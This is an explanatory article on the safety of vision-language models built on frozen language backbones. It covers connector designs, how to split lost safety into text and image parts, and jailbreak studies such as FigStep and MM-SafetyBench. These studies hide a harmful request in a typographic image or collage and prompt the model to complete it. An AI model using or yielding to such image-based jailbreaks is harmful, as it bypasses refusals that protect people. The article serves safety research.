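# Safety of vision-language models built on frozen language backbones

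## What freezing the language model means and what it rules out

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about scanned pages. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and a language model already trained on text, then train a connection between the two.

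In one family of these models, developers train the part that connects the vision encoder to the language model but leave the language model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what a network computes, unchanged. Most language models released to the public have learned to refuse harmful requests, and freezing the weights preserves what they learned. Given text alone, the model still refuses whatever it refused before, but it may answer the same request when an image comes with it. The usual explanation for lost refusals is that later training weakened them. That can't be the cause here, so these models are useful for studying other explanations.

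### Three parts, one of them frozen

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, attached vision to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters (a parameter is a weight). They write the whole arrangement in one line. Slightly simplified, it reads

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

where x is the image, q the question and a the answer. The image encoder E cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers describing what is there. The connector P converts those vectors into the format that the language model works with. The language model f receives the converted vectors, followed by the question in vector form, and gives a probability for each possible answer.

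This can work because of the embedding step, emb(q). A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each one. Everything after that lookup is arithmetic on vectors. A developer can therefore feed the model vectors that don't correspond to any word in its vocabulary, and the model will process them if they have the right length, even if it was never trained on images.

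The language backbone is the language model that a vision-language model is built on. It counts as frozen if no stage of the multimodal training updates its weights. Some developers also freeze the image encoder, but Meta kept training it for the vision models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) while holding the language weights fixed. Whether the encoder is frozen does not matter for the question of lost refusals, which concerns only the language backbone.

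Developers freeze the language model partly to save money. In Lee and colleagues' model, training adjusts only the connector, which has about 50 million parameters, or 0.007% of the total. Developers also want to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while it trains on something new. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a small version of its model. With the language backbone frozen, the model scored 70.7 overall on five captioning and question-answering benchmarks. The score fell to 62.7 when training also updated the backbone, and recovered only to 68.6 when the backbone's original text data was mixed back into the training.

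Those benchmarks did not test refusals. But if training on images can weaken a model's ability to answer questions, it can presumably also weaken its tendency to refuse some of them. This loss of refusal behaviour, caused by changes to the language model's weights, is the kind of forgetting that matters in the safety literature.

The frozen design became less common for a while. Lee and colleagues note that most current models update the encoder and the language model together, and that older frozen models did badly on hard tests. On MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with pictures, BLIP-2 scored 34.0% and MiniGPT-4 27.6%. Their own frozen model scored 71.4%, though it scored 63.6% with the pictures withheld, so the backbone accounted for much of the score. Anyone with a strong text-only model can now add usable vision to it cheaply, so the safety of the design matters again.

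### Where refusals come from

After pretraining, a language model simply continues the text it is given, so it may well answer a dangerous request. Developers then train it to refuse, generally in two steps. First, they fine-tune the model on written examples, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Then people or other models compare alternative answers, and developers train the model to make the preferred kind more probable. One method for this second step is direct preference optimisation, which Meta used for Llama 3.

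Safety training gives a language model a tendency to begin a refusal when the input resembles the harmful requests used in training. For a text-only model, all of those requests were text. The tendency is spread over the weights rather than contained in an identifiable filter.

This raises a concern about distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model meets in use and those its safety training covered. An unusual dialect is a small shift, while an image may be a large one. Lee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector inside their model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The value was 0.02 where the vectors enter the language backbone, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77, close to the end. Image vectors therefore start out very different from text vectors and grow more similar as they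 pass through the backbone. These measurements don't show how much of the model's refusal mechanism the image vectors miss along the way.

### How an image enters each design

Much later work followed the design of *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), which placed a small transformer, the Q-Former, between the image encoder and the language backbone. A transformer, the standard architecture of language models, is a stack of layers in which each position can draw on the others through an operation called attention. The Q-Former starts from 32 learned vectors, called queries. The queries exchange information with one another in every layer, and in every second layer they also draw on the image encoder's output through cross-attention, which is attention from one list of vectors to another. The Q-Former outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, whatever the size of the image. One of the encoders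 in the study produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, so the Q-Former passes on less than a tenth as many numbers as it receives from that encoder.

Li and colleagues train the Q-Former in two stages. In the first, without the language backbone, the Q-Former learns from captioned images to extract the visual information that relates to the text. It learns this by matching images to their captions, generating captions, and judging whether a given caption belongs to a given image. In the second stage, they attach the frozen language backbone. A linear layer resizes the Q-Former's 32 output vectors to the width of the backbone's word embeddings, and the model places them before the embedded text. The backbone then predicts the caption. Training passes the prediction error back through the frozen layers but updates only the Q-Former and the linear layer.

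The connector learns to produce whatever vectors make this particular language model write the right caption. Li and colleagues call these vectors soft visual prompts. They function as a prompt but are not made of words. The training objective does not reward keeping refusals intact or penalise breaking them.

BLIP-2 extracts the same 32 vectors from a picture regardless of the question. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) changed this by giving the user's instruction to the Q-Former as well as the language backbone, so that the instruction can influence what the queries extract from the image. If the question is about the colour of a car, the vectors can carry the colour. Training at this stage used 13 public datasets rewritten as instructions and changed only the Q-Former's weights. The backbones were FlanT5 and Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA.

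In InstructBLIP, the wording of a request affects the answer in two ways, which matters for safety. The request goes directly into the frozen backbone, and it also goes into a trained network that combines it with the image to produce the visual vectors. The same image therefore produces different visual vectors for different requests.

*MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, trains only a single linear layer, which multiplies each vector by a matrix and adds a constant. The layer connects BLIP-2's image encoder and already trained Q-Former to Vicuna, and all three stay frozen. The researchers first trained the layer for 20,000 steps on about 5 million captioned images, which took about ten hours on four graphics processors. The resulting model repeated itself and produced sentence fragments, so they prepared about 3,500 longer image descriptions, set them in Vicuna's conversation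 format with the image vectors inside the user's turn, and trained the layer for 400 more steps, which took seven minutes.

The visual side of MiniGPT-4 received only seven minutes of conversational training, and the instructions were all variants of a request to describe the picture. The rules for cleaning the training data also deleted stock apologies from the descriptions. This was routine cleanup and probably had little effect over 400 steps, but it shows that the training was not meant to teach the model to refuse requests.

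In all three models the image arrives as extra vectors in the same sequence as the text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats BLIP-2 as the template for this pattern of frozen networks with a trained bridge between them. Flamingo, which came out earlier, keeps the image vectors out of the text sequence altogether. A module called the Perceiver Resampler boils the image down to 64 vectors. New layers, inserted between the frozen ones, then let each text position read those vectors. Each new block has a cross-attention part and an ordinary feed-forward part, and each part has its own gate:

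h′ = h + tanh(α₁) · CrossAttention(h, V)

h″ = h′ + tanh(α₂) · FeedForward(h′)

Here h is the vector that a frozen layer outputs at some text position, V is the set of 64 image vectors, and α₁ and α₂ are each a single learned number. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and tanh(0) = 0.

Training starts with both α at zero, so the first line gives h′ = h + 0 = h, whatever the cross-attention has computed, and the second gives h″ = h′ = h. The next frozen layer therefore receives exactly the vector it would have received in the original language model. This holds at every inserted block, so the final output is also the same as the original model's for any picture. Alayrac and colleagues chose this so that training would begin from a working language model. Without the gates, they saw unstable training and lower scores.

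The gates open during training, and in the small model, which has a new block at every layer, they opened quickly throughout the stack. Once the gates are open, the frozen weights operate on altered vectors, so the guarantee that held at the start no longer applies to requests with an image.

Freezing the language model may not fully preserve its text-only behavior either. With no image present, the cross-attention part has no visual input and can be omitted. The feed-forward part takes only h′ as input, and the formula does not remove it when the image is missing. If α₂ is no longer zero, that part changes text-only answers unless the software skips the new blocks when there is no image. Meta's report on Llama 3, whose vision models also use cross-attention, states that adding vision leaves text-only performance unaffected. For other models of this type, someone has to check how the code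 handles text-only input.

*OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023), an open reproduction of Flamingo, is a smaller exception. Most of its versions also train the embeddings of two special markers, one for where an image appears and one for the end of a stretch of text. Ordinary text contains neither marker, so training them does not affect the text-only argument.

### Models that look frozen and are not

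Models with similar names can differ in whether their backbones are frozen. MiniGPT-v2 comes from the group behind MiniGPT-4 and has the same overall plan, but Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MiniGPT-v2*, also trained its backbone, Llama-2-Chat, by low-rank adaptation. This method leaves a large weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA instead of W. It saves memory, and people often describe the original weights as frozen, but the addition applies to every input, including plain text. The researchers also added a text-only dataset to the last stage of training because they had found that long vision-language training can reduce a model's ability to converse, a problem they would not have needed to fix if the backbone had been left unmodified. *MiniGPT-5* (2023) also adds low-rank modules to its backbone, Vicuna, so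 that backbone isn't frozen either.

*LLaMA-Adapter V2* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2023) modifies even less of the language model. It unfreezes the normalisation layers, which rescale the vectors between other operations, and gives each linear layer a trainable bias b and scale s, so that Wx becomes s · (Wx + b). These additions amount to about 0.04% of the model, but they affect every layer, so the language model is not strictly frozen. According to the same paper, LLaVA, one of the most widely studied vision-language models, fine-tunes its entire language model.

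MiniGPT-4's training updates only one linear layer, but that paper's comparison table lists it as tuning 13 billion parameters. The count appears to include the earlier fine-tuning that turned LLaMA into Vicuna. A reader relying on the table could therefore mistake MiniGPT-4 for a model whose language backbone was trained rather than frozen.

The original *LLaMA-Adapter* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023) changes how LLaMA behaves on text even though it freezes all of the original weights. It adds learned vectors, called adaption prompts, to LLaMA's upper layers, with gates that start at zero much as Flamingo's do. These prompts act on plain text as well, by design, and the researchers trained them on 52,000 text examples to make LLaMA follow instructions. The inference about forgetting therefore holds only if the model performs the same computation on text as it did before, which frozen weights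 alone don't guarantee.

### Splitting the loss in two

Researchers measure how much safety a model has lost by sending it a set of harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get a harmful answer. Some studies have people or another language model judge the answers, while others count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, so the rate cannot be interpreted without knowing the study's judging rule. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines.

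When requests include images, the refusal rate and the attack success rate may not add up to 100%, because a model can also reply with nonsense, or describe the picture and ignore the request. If a model refuses 40 of 100 requests, gives harmful answers to 25 and gives useless replies to the other 35, its refusal rate is 40% and its attack success rate is 25%. A new image encoder that makes the model more coherent may turn some of those useless replies into harmful answers, which would raise the attack success rate even though the model refuses as often as before.

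Useless replies are common enough to matter. When Lee and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 benchmark questions that involved several images, 44.5% of its responses contained no answer their software could read, compared with 1.7% for the same questions without the images. These were harmless multiple-choice questions, but there is no reason to think harmful ones would avoid the problem.

Now write T₀ for the original language model's attack success rate on harmful text, T for the vision-language model's rate on the same text with no image, and I for its rate when an image comes with the request. T is the text-only baseline. The total loss of safety splits like this:

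I − T₀ = (T − T₀) + (I − T)

This is trivial arithmetic, since T cancels, but freezing makes it useful by fixing the first bracket. If the model performs the same computation on text as its backbone did, then T = T₀ and the first bracket is zero by construction. The entire loss is then in the second bracket, the part that appears only when there is an image.

Suppose a chat model gives harmful answers to 8 of 200 requests, or 4%. A developer freezes the model and attaches an image encoder through a trained connector. On text alone, the model still gives harmful answers to 8 of the 200 requests. With an image attached to each request, it gives harmful answers to 62, or 31%. The increase of 27 percentage points appears only when images are attached.

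A second developer starts from the same chat model and trains its weights along with the connector. This version gives 30 harmful answers on text alone (15%) and 74 with images (37%). The total loss is 33 percentage points, of which 11 appear on text alone and 22 more appear when images are added. The two models therefore have different problems, even though their final figures, 31% and 37%, are similar. A defence that inspects images would not remove the third of the second model's loss that appears on text alone.

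The split is also less informative for the second model because its altered weights process requests that come with images. Some of its 22 points may therefore come from forgetting that shows up only when an image is present, and the split cannot separate these out. None of the frozen model's 27 points can come from forgetting, because its language weights were not altered.

In a real experiment, differences in the test setup can create a gap between T and T₀. To avoid this, both models must receive the text in the same format. If answers are sampled randomly, two runs of the same model will differ by chance, so a small gap may mean nothing. Numerical precision can also differ. Li and colleagues converted BLIP-2's frozen networks to 16-bit numbers and found no loss of performance, but such rounding can occasionally change an answer. The no-image condition must leave out the image entirely,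 because even a blank white picture passes through the encoder and the connector and puts vectors in front of the text. In Lee and colleagues' tests of GLM-5.3, the control condition properly removed both the image and the placeholders that mark its position.

### What freezing does not exclude

A frozen backbone's behavior can still change, because the newly trained connector feeds its output directly into it. Lee and colleagues found a clear case of this while working on something else. They trained connectors for frozen Qwen3 models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer, but the space for reasoning was always empty in the training examples. They then switched reasoning on and tested the models on a harder version of the MMMU questions. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, wrote any reasoning in only 19% of its responses, and the next size up in 26%. The two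 largest did so in 81% and 62%. A second round of training, which again changed only the connector, brought the reasoning back.

That study examined reasoning rather than refusal and didn't test harmful requests, but it establishes that a connector can suppress a trained behavior of a frozen backbone. Gao and colleagues had earlier found something similar with LLaMA-Adapter. When they trained its added parts on image captions, the visual features took over and the model's ability to follow instructions deteriorated quickly, even though the LLaMA weights were frozen. Lee and colleagues advise against relying on refusals trained into the connector. In their view, whatever a connector has learned acts on the frozen model like an instruction in the prompt, and a stronger prompt can override it.

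The text around a request can also affect safety. Chat models learn to refuse within a particular template, the fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's, and often with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. The developers of a vision-language model may keep these or replace them. MiniGPT-4 follows Vicuna's conversation format but inserts image markers into the user's turn. BLIP-2's tests used a minimal template with a question and a space for the answer. If the new software drops a system prompt that some refusals depended on, the model becomes less safe on text as well, even though no weight has changed. This would show up in the first bracket, which ought to be zero. So when an experiment finds a clear gap between T and T₀ in a model that really is frozen, the template and the system prompt are the first things to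 check.

Finally, freezing preserves the language model's existing safety behavior, even if it has very little. Some versions of BLIP-2 use OPT, a text predictor without instruction training, and a model like that rarely refuses harmful requests. Suppose its attack success rate is 60% on text and 62% with images. In a paper that reports no text-only baseline, the 62% would look like a failure of the vision-language design, even though adding images raised the rate by only 2 percentage points.

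## The same harmful request given as text and as an image

The most direct test of a frozen model's refusals is to send it a harmful request as text, then send the same request as a picture of the words (a typographic image). The weights are the same in both runs, so any clear difference in the responses comes from the input.

### FigStep

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) ran this test on six open models in *FigStep*. They had GPT-4 write 500 questions, 50 on each of ten topics that OpenAI and Meta restrict in their usage policies, and checked the questions by hand. Seven of the topics, including illegal activity, hate speech and malware, are plainly harmful. The other three are legal, financial and health advice. One health question asks whether a headache is a sign of a brain tumour, and a model fails if it gives personal advice that a professional ought to review.

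The attack puts the harmful part of the request in an image, reworded as a heading whose content is missing, and uses an innocuous text prompt to ask the model to fill in that content. The researchers tried each question five times and counted the attack as successful if any of the five answers was prohibited. They read the answers themselves, about 66,000 over the whole study, because they found automatic judges too unreliable.

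Three of the six models were versions of MiniGPT-4, all with frozen backbones. The most informative version used Llama-2-Chat-7B, which Meta had trained extensively to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate against it was 23.8% when the questions were given as text and 82.6% when they were given as typographic images.

The overall success rate for text overstates how often the backbone, Llama-2-Chat, complied with plainly harmful requests. Of the 119 questions that succeeded as text, 101 were among the 150 requests for advice. On the seven plainly harmful topics, only 18 of 350 requests (5.14%) succeeded as text. Putting the same 350 requests in images raised the number of successes to 269 (76.86%).

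Gong and colleagues describe five tries per question for FigStep but are less explicit about how many the plain text questions got. If those got only one each, the comparison would be unfair, but extra tries could not have raised the text result close to 77%. When each try succeeds with probability p, at least one of five independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. For p = 5.14%, that is 23%, or less if some questions are easier than others.

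### The picture or the wording

FigStep changes both the wording and the form of a request, so the main comparison can't show which matters. To find out, the paper tested 50 of the questions, five per topic, on the Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4, presenting each in six ways.

| What the model received | Questions that succeeded, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original question as text | 9 (18%) |
| Reworded request as text | 14 (28%) |
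| Reworded request and the instruction to complete it, all as text | 15 (30%) |
| Reworded request as an image, with no text | 17 (34%) |
| Original question as an image, with text asking for an answer | 13 (26%) |
| Reworded request as an image, with the instruction as text (FigStep) | 45 (90%) |

The figure rises from 30% to 90% when the harmful part of the request moves from the text into the image. The content is the same in both conditions, and nothing else differs substantially. In LLaVA-1.5, whose language weights were trained, the figure also rises, from 60% to 92%.

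Fifty questions is a small sample, so it's worth working out how much of that gap could be luck. The standard error of the difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, each measured on n questions, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ) = √( 0.3 × 0.7/50 + 0.9 × 0.1/50 ) ≈ 0.077

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 15 percentage points, so the gap of 60 points could plausibly be anything from 45 to 75. This formula is meant for two unrelated sets of questions, but both formats used the same 50 questions. A paired calculation requires the number of questions that succeeded as text and failed as images. The paper doesn't give that number, but it can't be more than five, because only five questions failed as images. In the worst case, the margin grows to about 18 points and the gap could be anywhere from 42 to 78, still well above zero.

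The advice questions, which make up 15 of the 50, don't account for the difference either. Only five questions failed as images, so at least 30 of the 35 plainly harmful ones (86%) succeeded. As text, at most 15 of those 35 (43%) succeeded, and only if every advice question failed.

In the other rows, a picture of the original question with a polite request to answer it worked 13 times, against 9 for the same question as text, a difference well within chance. If refusal training simply had no effect on images, the picture should have worked well. Using an image or asking the model to complete something achieved little on its own, but combining them worked well. Gong and colleagues think that a direct request for an answer is more likely to trigger a refusal than a request to fill in a list. MiniGPT-4 may also have misread some of the pictures or just described them.

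The attack's success depends on how well the model reads text in images. When Gong and colleagues wrote the requests by hand instead of printing them, success on MiniGPT-4 fell from 72% to 22%. With random fonts and colours it was 46%. The starting figure is 72% rather than 90% because an AI judge scored these runs. A model that reads poorly is therefore safer against this attack even if it is no better at recognising harmful requests. The researchers also added a standing instruction to check images for harmful text and refuse, which reduced success from 90% to 80%, a difference of five questions.

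### What the embedding plots add

The researchers then looked at the vectors inside the models. They had GPT-4 write 50 harmless questions on each of three topics to compare with the prohibited ones, and put all the questions into three formats: plain text, the full FigStep content as text, and FigStep itself. For each input, they took a vector from the last layer of the language backbone. They plotted these vectors with t-SNE, which maps them to two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together.

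In MiniGPT-4, harmless and prohibited questions formed separate clusters in both text formats but overlapped when FigStep presented them as images. Gong and colleagues conclude that the connector passes an image's meaning to the language model but not the distinctions that refusals depend on.

The plots are consistent with that, but they are weaker evidence than they look. By a language model's last layer, the next word is largely determined, so the vectors for two questions will differ if the model is about to refuse one and answer the other, and will be similar if it is about to start a list for both. The overlap may therefore show only that the model stopped refusing, without explaining why. Vectors from earlier layers, before the answer is determined, would be more informative.

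### Vicuna and CogVLM

The other two versions of MiniGPT-4 use Vicuna, which has much weaker safety training. With Vicuna-13B, attack success rose from 83.4% to 85.2%. That is 9 more questions out of 500, which is within the margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so there may have been no rise. However, the test had little room to detect an effect, because the model already answered all but 83 of the questions when they were given as text. With Vicuna-7B the rise was larger, from 50.6% to 68.0%. It might have been larger still if the model had understood the task better, since the researchers noticed that a considerable share of its replies to the images were meaningless.

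CogVLM had the biggest rise in the study, from 8.2% to 87.0%. This is also the least trustworthy result, because of how the model works.

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *CogVLM*, thought that designs like MiniGPT-4's asked too much of a frozen backbone, whose layers had only ever learned to process text. They also saw what happened when they trained the language weights on image captions. After 2,500 steps the model scored 24.9 on MMLU, a text exam with four options per question, which is what guessing would get. Their solution was to leave the backbone, Vicuna-1.5-7B, as it was and give every layer a second set of weights for image positions only. They call this second set the visual expert. In the attention step, the vector xᵢ at position i becomes a query as follows:

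qᵢ = W_T · xᵢ if position i holds text

qᵢ = W_I · xᵢ if position i holds part of an image

W_T is the original frozen matrix. W_I starts as a copy of it and changes during training. The same rule applies to the keys and values, which determine what other positions can read, and to the feed-forward part of each layer. Text positions still use Vicuna's own weights, but they can attend to image positions that the trained weights have processed. The full version of this design performed better in a short trial run, scoring 80.0 on a standard set of questions about photographs, compared with 73.8 when the researchers trained only the small network between the encoder and the backbone.

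If there is no image, no position uses W_I. CogVLM's text-only answers should therefore be Vicuna's, as Wang and colleagues themselves point out.

Gong and colleagues read the replies behind the 8.2% and found that most were neither harmful answers nor refusals. Asked a harmful question as plain text, CogVLM would reply that the image mentioned no specific method, although there was no image. A text-only chat model would not be expected to reply that way. In the 50-question test, neither of the reworded text versions ever succeeded, and one produced replies that were close to gibberish. Those replies had an average perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, of 212, compared with about 9 for CogVLM's replies to FigStep.

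Something must have changed between Vicuna and the chat version of CogVLM. Gong and colleagues list only the connector and the visual expert as trainable. Wang and colleagues describe the first stages of training clearly, but for the chat version they mention unfreezing the image encoder without listing what else they trained. The language weights may have changed at that stage, or the software may format text-only questions in a way that suggests an image is present. Either way, the low text baseline mostly reflects the model's confusion. The rise of 79 percentage points combines lost refusals with better understanding of the task, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

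### MM-SafetyBench

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built a larger test, *MM-SafetyBench*, at about the same time and got much lower numbers. They had GPT-4 write 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios and identify the key phrase in each question, usually the harmful object or activity. They then made three pictures per question, for a total of 5,040 text-image pairs. One picture is an illustration of the phrase made by an image generator, another shows the phrase as written text, and the third places the illustration above the written phrase. The accompanying text is the original question with the key phrase replaced by a reference to the picture.

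GPT-4 also judged the answers, by rules that depended on the scenario. For eight scenarios, such as fraud and physical harm, an answer was unsafe if it contained harmful content. For two political scenarios, an answer was unsafe unless the model declined to take part, and for legal, financial and health advice, unless the model said it wasn't qualified. Three engineers checked GPT-4's judgments and found them about as good as human ones. Liu and colleagues measured refusals separately, by checking whether each answer opened with a refusal.

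In the full table for MiniGPT-4, attack success averaged 36.09% across all scenarios with text and 46.06% with the combined picture. This modest difference averages over two very different groups of scenarios. In the political and advice scenarios, MiniGPT-4 failed almost every time even without a picture, which left the image little room to raise the failure rate. The percentages convert to 659 failures out of 708 questions with text and 644 with the combined picture.

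In the eight plainly harmful scenarios, by contrast, MiniGPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 7 of 972 questions with text and 169 (17%) with the combined picture. The rate rose from 0% to 17.53% on illegal activity and from 2.08% to 27.08% on physical harm. Typographic images alone produced 159 unsafe answers and illustrations alone produced 66, so the written phrase accounted for most of the increase. Generated illustrations contain no reliable text to read, so it seems that a depiction of the harmful thing can also get past some refusals, though less often.

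Liu and colleagues tested twelve models, several of which have trained or modified language weights, including LLaVA, MiniGPT-v2 and LLaMA-Adapter V2. They also tested InstructBLIP, which is frozen, and CogVLM, which is supposed to be, but the paper shows their results as charts without a table of text-only baselines, so they can't be used to measure how much the image adds. No model had both a low attack success rate and a high refusal rate. Models that looked safe had often misread the image, or had described it and ignored the question. Liu and colleagues give CogVLM as an example, saying that its training against invented details kept it from using its knowledge. A warning placed before each question lowered attack success on every model, sharply on LLaVA-1.5 and much less on the others, which were worse at following instructions.

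### Why the two results differ

Gong and colleagues measured 77% on a frozen MiniGPT-4 across the seven plainly harmful topics, while Liu and colleagues measured 17% on a model with the same name across eight similar scenarios. Both groups used GPT-4 to write questions from nearly the same usage policies, so something else must explain the gap.

The backbone probably doesn't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues don't state which language model their MiniGPT-4 was built on, but 7 unsafe answers to 972 text questions would be surprisingly few for Vicuna. That rate looks much more like Llama-2-Chat's, the backbone used in the 77% result.

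The number of tries accounts for a good part of the difference. MM-SafetyBench appears to score a single answer per picture. Gong and colleagues allowed five tries on their 50-question set, and success on MiniGPT-4 was 90%. With one try it was about 60%, and with ten it was 98%. Five tries is a fair measure of what a determined attacker could get, since an attacker can ask again, while one try is closer to how often an ordinary exchange would go wrong.

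The measured success rate also depends on who judges the replies. On those 50 questions, the researchers counted a success rate of 90% for FigStep and 18% for the plain text questions, while an AI judge counted 72% and 12%. The gap between text and image is large by either count. As an example of a mistake by the AI judge, Gong and colleagues give a reply explaining how to draw up a contract, which they counted as a violation and the judge didn't. Some of the disagreement is therefore about whether advice of that kind is harmful.

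The attacks also differ. MM-SafetyBench hides one phrase in the picture and asks directly for steps in the text, while FigStep puts the whole request in the picture and asks the model to complete something. To measure how much this matters, Gong and colleagues ran MM-SafetyBench's method on their own Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4, with five tries. They used 150 questions on illegal activity, hate speech and malware, none of which had succeeded as plain text.

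MM-SafetyBench's method succeeded on 49 of the 150, or 33%, and FigStep succeeded on 103, or 69%. In Liu and colleagues' own test, MM-SafetyBench's method succeeded 48 times out of 304, or 16%, on the three matching scenarios. The more generous counting, different questions and different judges together roughly doubled the success rate for the same attack, and changing the attack roughly doubled it again. These differences explain most of the disagreement, even if neither group made a mistake.

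The same experiment included five attacks that use only text. The best of them, which buries the request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 64 of the 150 requests. Optimised images, whose pixels an algorithm has adjusted to change the output, succeeded on 23. An attacker could therefore get past Llama-2-Chat's refusals with text alone by disguising the request, but putting the request in an image made it easier.

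### Later tests

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, repeated FigStep independently. They pooled 1,445 harmful questions from earlier collections, including Gong and colleagues' own, and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge. The MiniGPT-4 they tested had a frozen Vicuna-7B backbone. Attack success was 9.68% with text and 35.99% with typographic images. Both figures are well below Gong and colleagues' 50.6% and 68.0% for the same design, as one would expect from a stricter judge and a set with fewer requests for advice (about a tenth of the questions, compared with three tenths in the original). The rise of 26 percentage points is larger than the original 17, and with this many questions its margin of error is only about 3 points.

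They also counted answers that contained a stock refusal phrase, such as an apology or a statement that the model cannot help. The share of MiniGPT-4's answers with such a phrase fell from 12.9% for text to 0.14% for images. For CogVLM it fell from 26.9% to zero, while the share of harmful answers rose from 6.95% to 16.36%. Visible refusals almost disappeared in both models, but Llama Guard still classified most answers to images as not harmful, so a large share of the replies apparently neither refused the request nor gave useful help.

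Chen, Han and colleagues also tested Vicuna-7B on its own, so their study, unlike the other two, allows a comparison between the backbone and the frozen model. On text, Llama Guard's counts were similar, at 10.97% for Vicuna and 9.68% for MiniGPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance. But Vicuna used a refusal phrase in 43.2% of its answers, more than three times as often as MiniGPT-4.

That gap should not exist if the weights are the same. The two models probably use different versions of Vicuna. Gong and colleagues list MiniGPT-4's backbone as version 0, and later versions refuse more. A different conversation template or a missing system prompt could have the same effect. Chen, Han and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. It doesn't affect the comparison between text and image within MiniGPT-4, but it means researchers can't simply copy a frozen model's text baseline from a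 published result for "Vicuna".

Recent studies have repeated the attack on newer models, but they don't describe any of these models as having a frozen backbone. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025), from the company Enkrypt AI, tested Llama 4, GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o. Text-only requests rarely worked. On Llama 4, FigStep succeeded on 9.1% of general harmful requests and 75% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The samples are small, with roughly 60 and 100 requests per method, but a difference that large is unlikely to be noise. It suggests that safety training on images, where developers have done any, covers some subjects much better than others.

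In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tried FigStep once on each of 313 requests. It succeeded on 0% of them with GPT-4o, 1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13% with Qwen3-VL-8B, 29% with Gemma-3-4B and 73% with GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Gong and colleagues had reported 48% for GPT-4o, compared with 28% with text, using 50 questions and repeated tries. The scoring rules explain part of the gap between the two GPT-4o results, and OpenAI may also have improved the model between the studies. A success rate for FigStep therefore applies only to a particular model at a particular time.

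Unlike the FigStep paper, the 2026 study included a control in which a harmful text request came with an unrelated, harmless picture. On GPT-4o, 1.3% of requests succeeded as plain text and none with the harmless picture. When the picture was a collage that carried parts of the request, 28.4% succeeded. The pattern was similar on the other models, with one exception. Liu and colleagues had found the same pattern in a small trial on LLaVA-1.5. An unrelated photograph left attack success at 5.1% for illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech, while a relevant one raised it considerably. In these models, at least, the effect of an image on refusals depends on what the image contains.

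It is less clear how much the picture's relevance to the request matters. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues kept the wording of each request but replaced the illustrations in its collage with ones made for a different request. Attack success fell by 12 percentage points on Qwen3-VL-8B but did not change significantly on the other four models.

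## The view that safety training does not extend to image inputs

A frozen backbone that refuses a request given as text but answers the same request given as a picture still has the ability to refuse. According to the distribution-shift explanation, the picture doesn't trigger that ability. Developers used only text to teach the backbone when to refuse, and the vectors a connector produces may be too unlike text for that training to apply.

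### Learning to read images and learning to refuse

In these models, image understanding and refusal are trained on different data. MiniGPT-4's visual side learned from millions of captioned images, enough to recognise a wide range of objects and read printed words. Its refusals come from the text-only training of its language backbone, and it was never trained to refuse harmful images. If each ability extends only about as far as its training data, the model will understand many harmful images but have no particular tendency to refuse them.

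Researchers can test this view by looking at hidden states, the vectors that each layer of a model passes to the next. If the view is right, a request's hidden states should differ between its text and image versions in a way that affects refusal. Moving the image version's hidden states towards the text version's should then restore refusals without changing the weights.

Behavioural evidence also suggests that it matters whether a request comes as text or images, even when both versions are unusual. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, encoded harmful requests and gave the model a key for decoding them, either as text or as images. On Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.7% of requests succeeded in the text version and 40.9% in the image version, with five tries at each. Safety training probably contained little that resembled either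 version, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the gap. However, Claude isn't known to have a frozen backbone, and Anthropic may have trained it to refuse some harmful images.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measures attention in the layers where refusals form. When models reliably refused harmful text, the harmful words received 16.23% of the attention that went to text. When the risk was in the image and the models failed to refuse, the risky parts of the image received 2.98% of the attention that went to the image. This fits the explanation, but an image usually takes up many more positions than a short question, so any one part of it will tend to get a smaller share. The comparison is also between refusals and failures, which might differ in attention whatever caused the failures.

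### Harmless pictures beside harmful text

An image might weaken refusals because it contains harmful content that the model fails to treat as harmful, or because its mere presence disrupts the model's response to harmful text.

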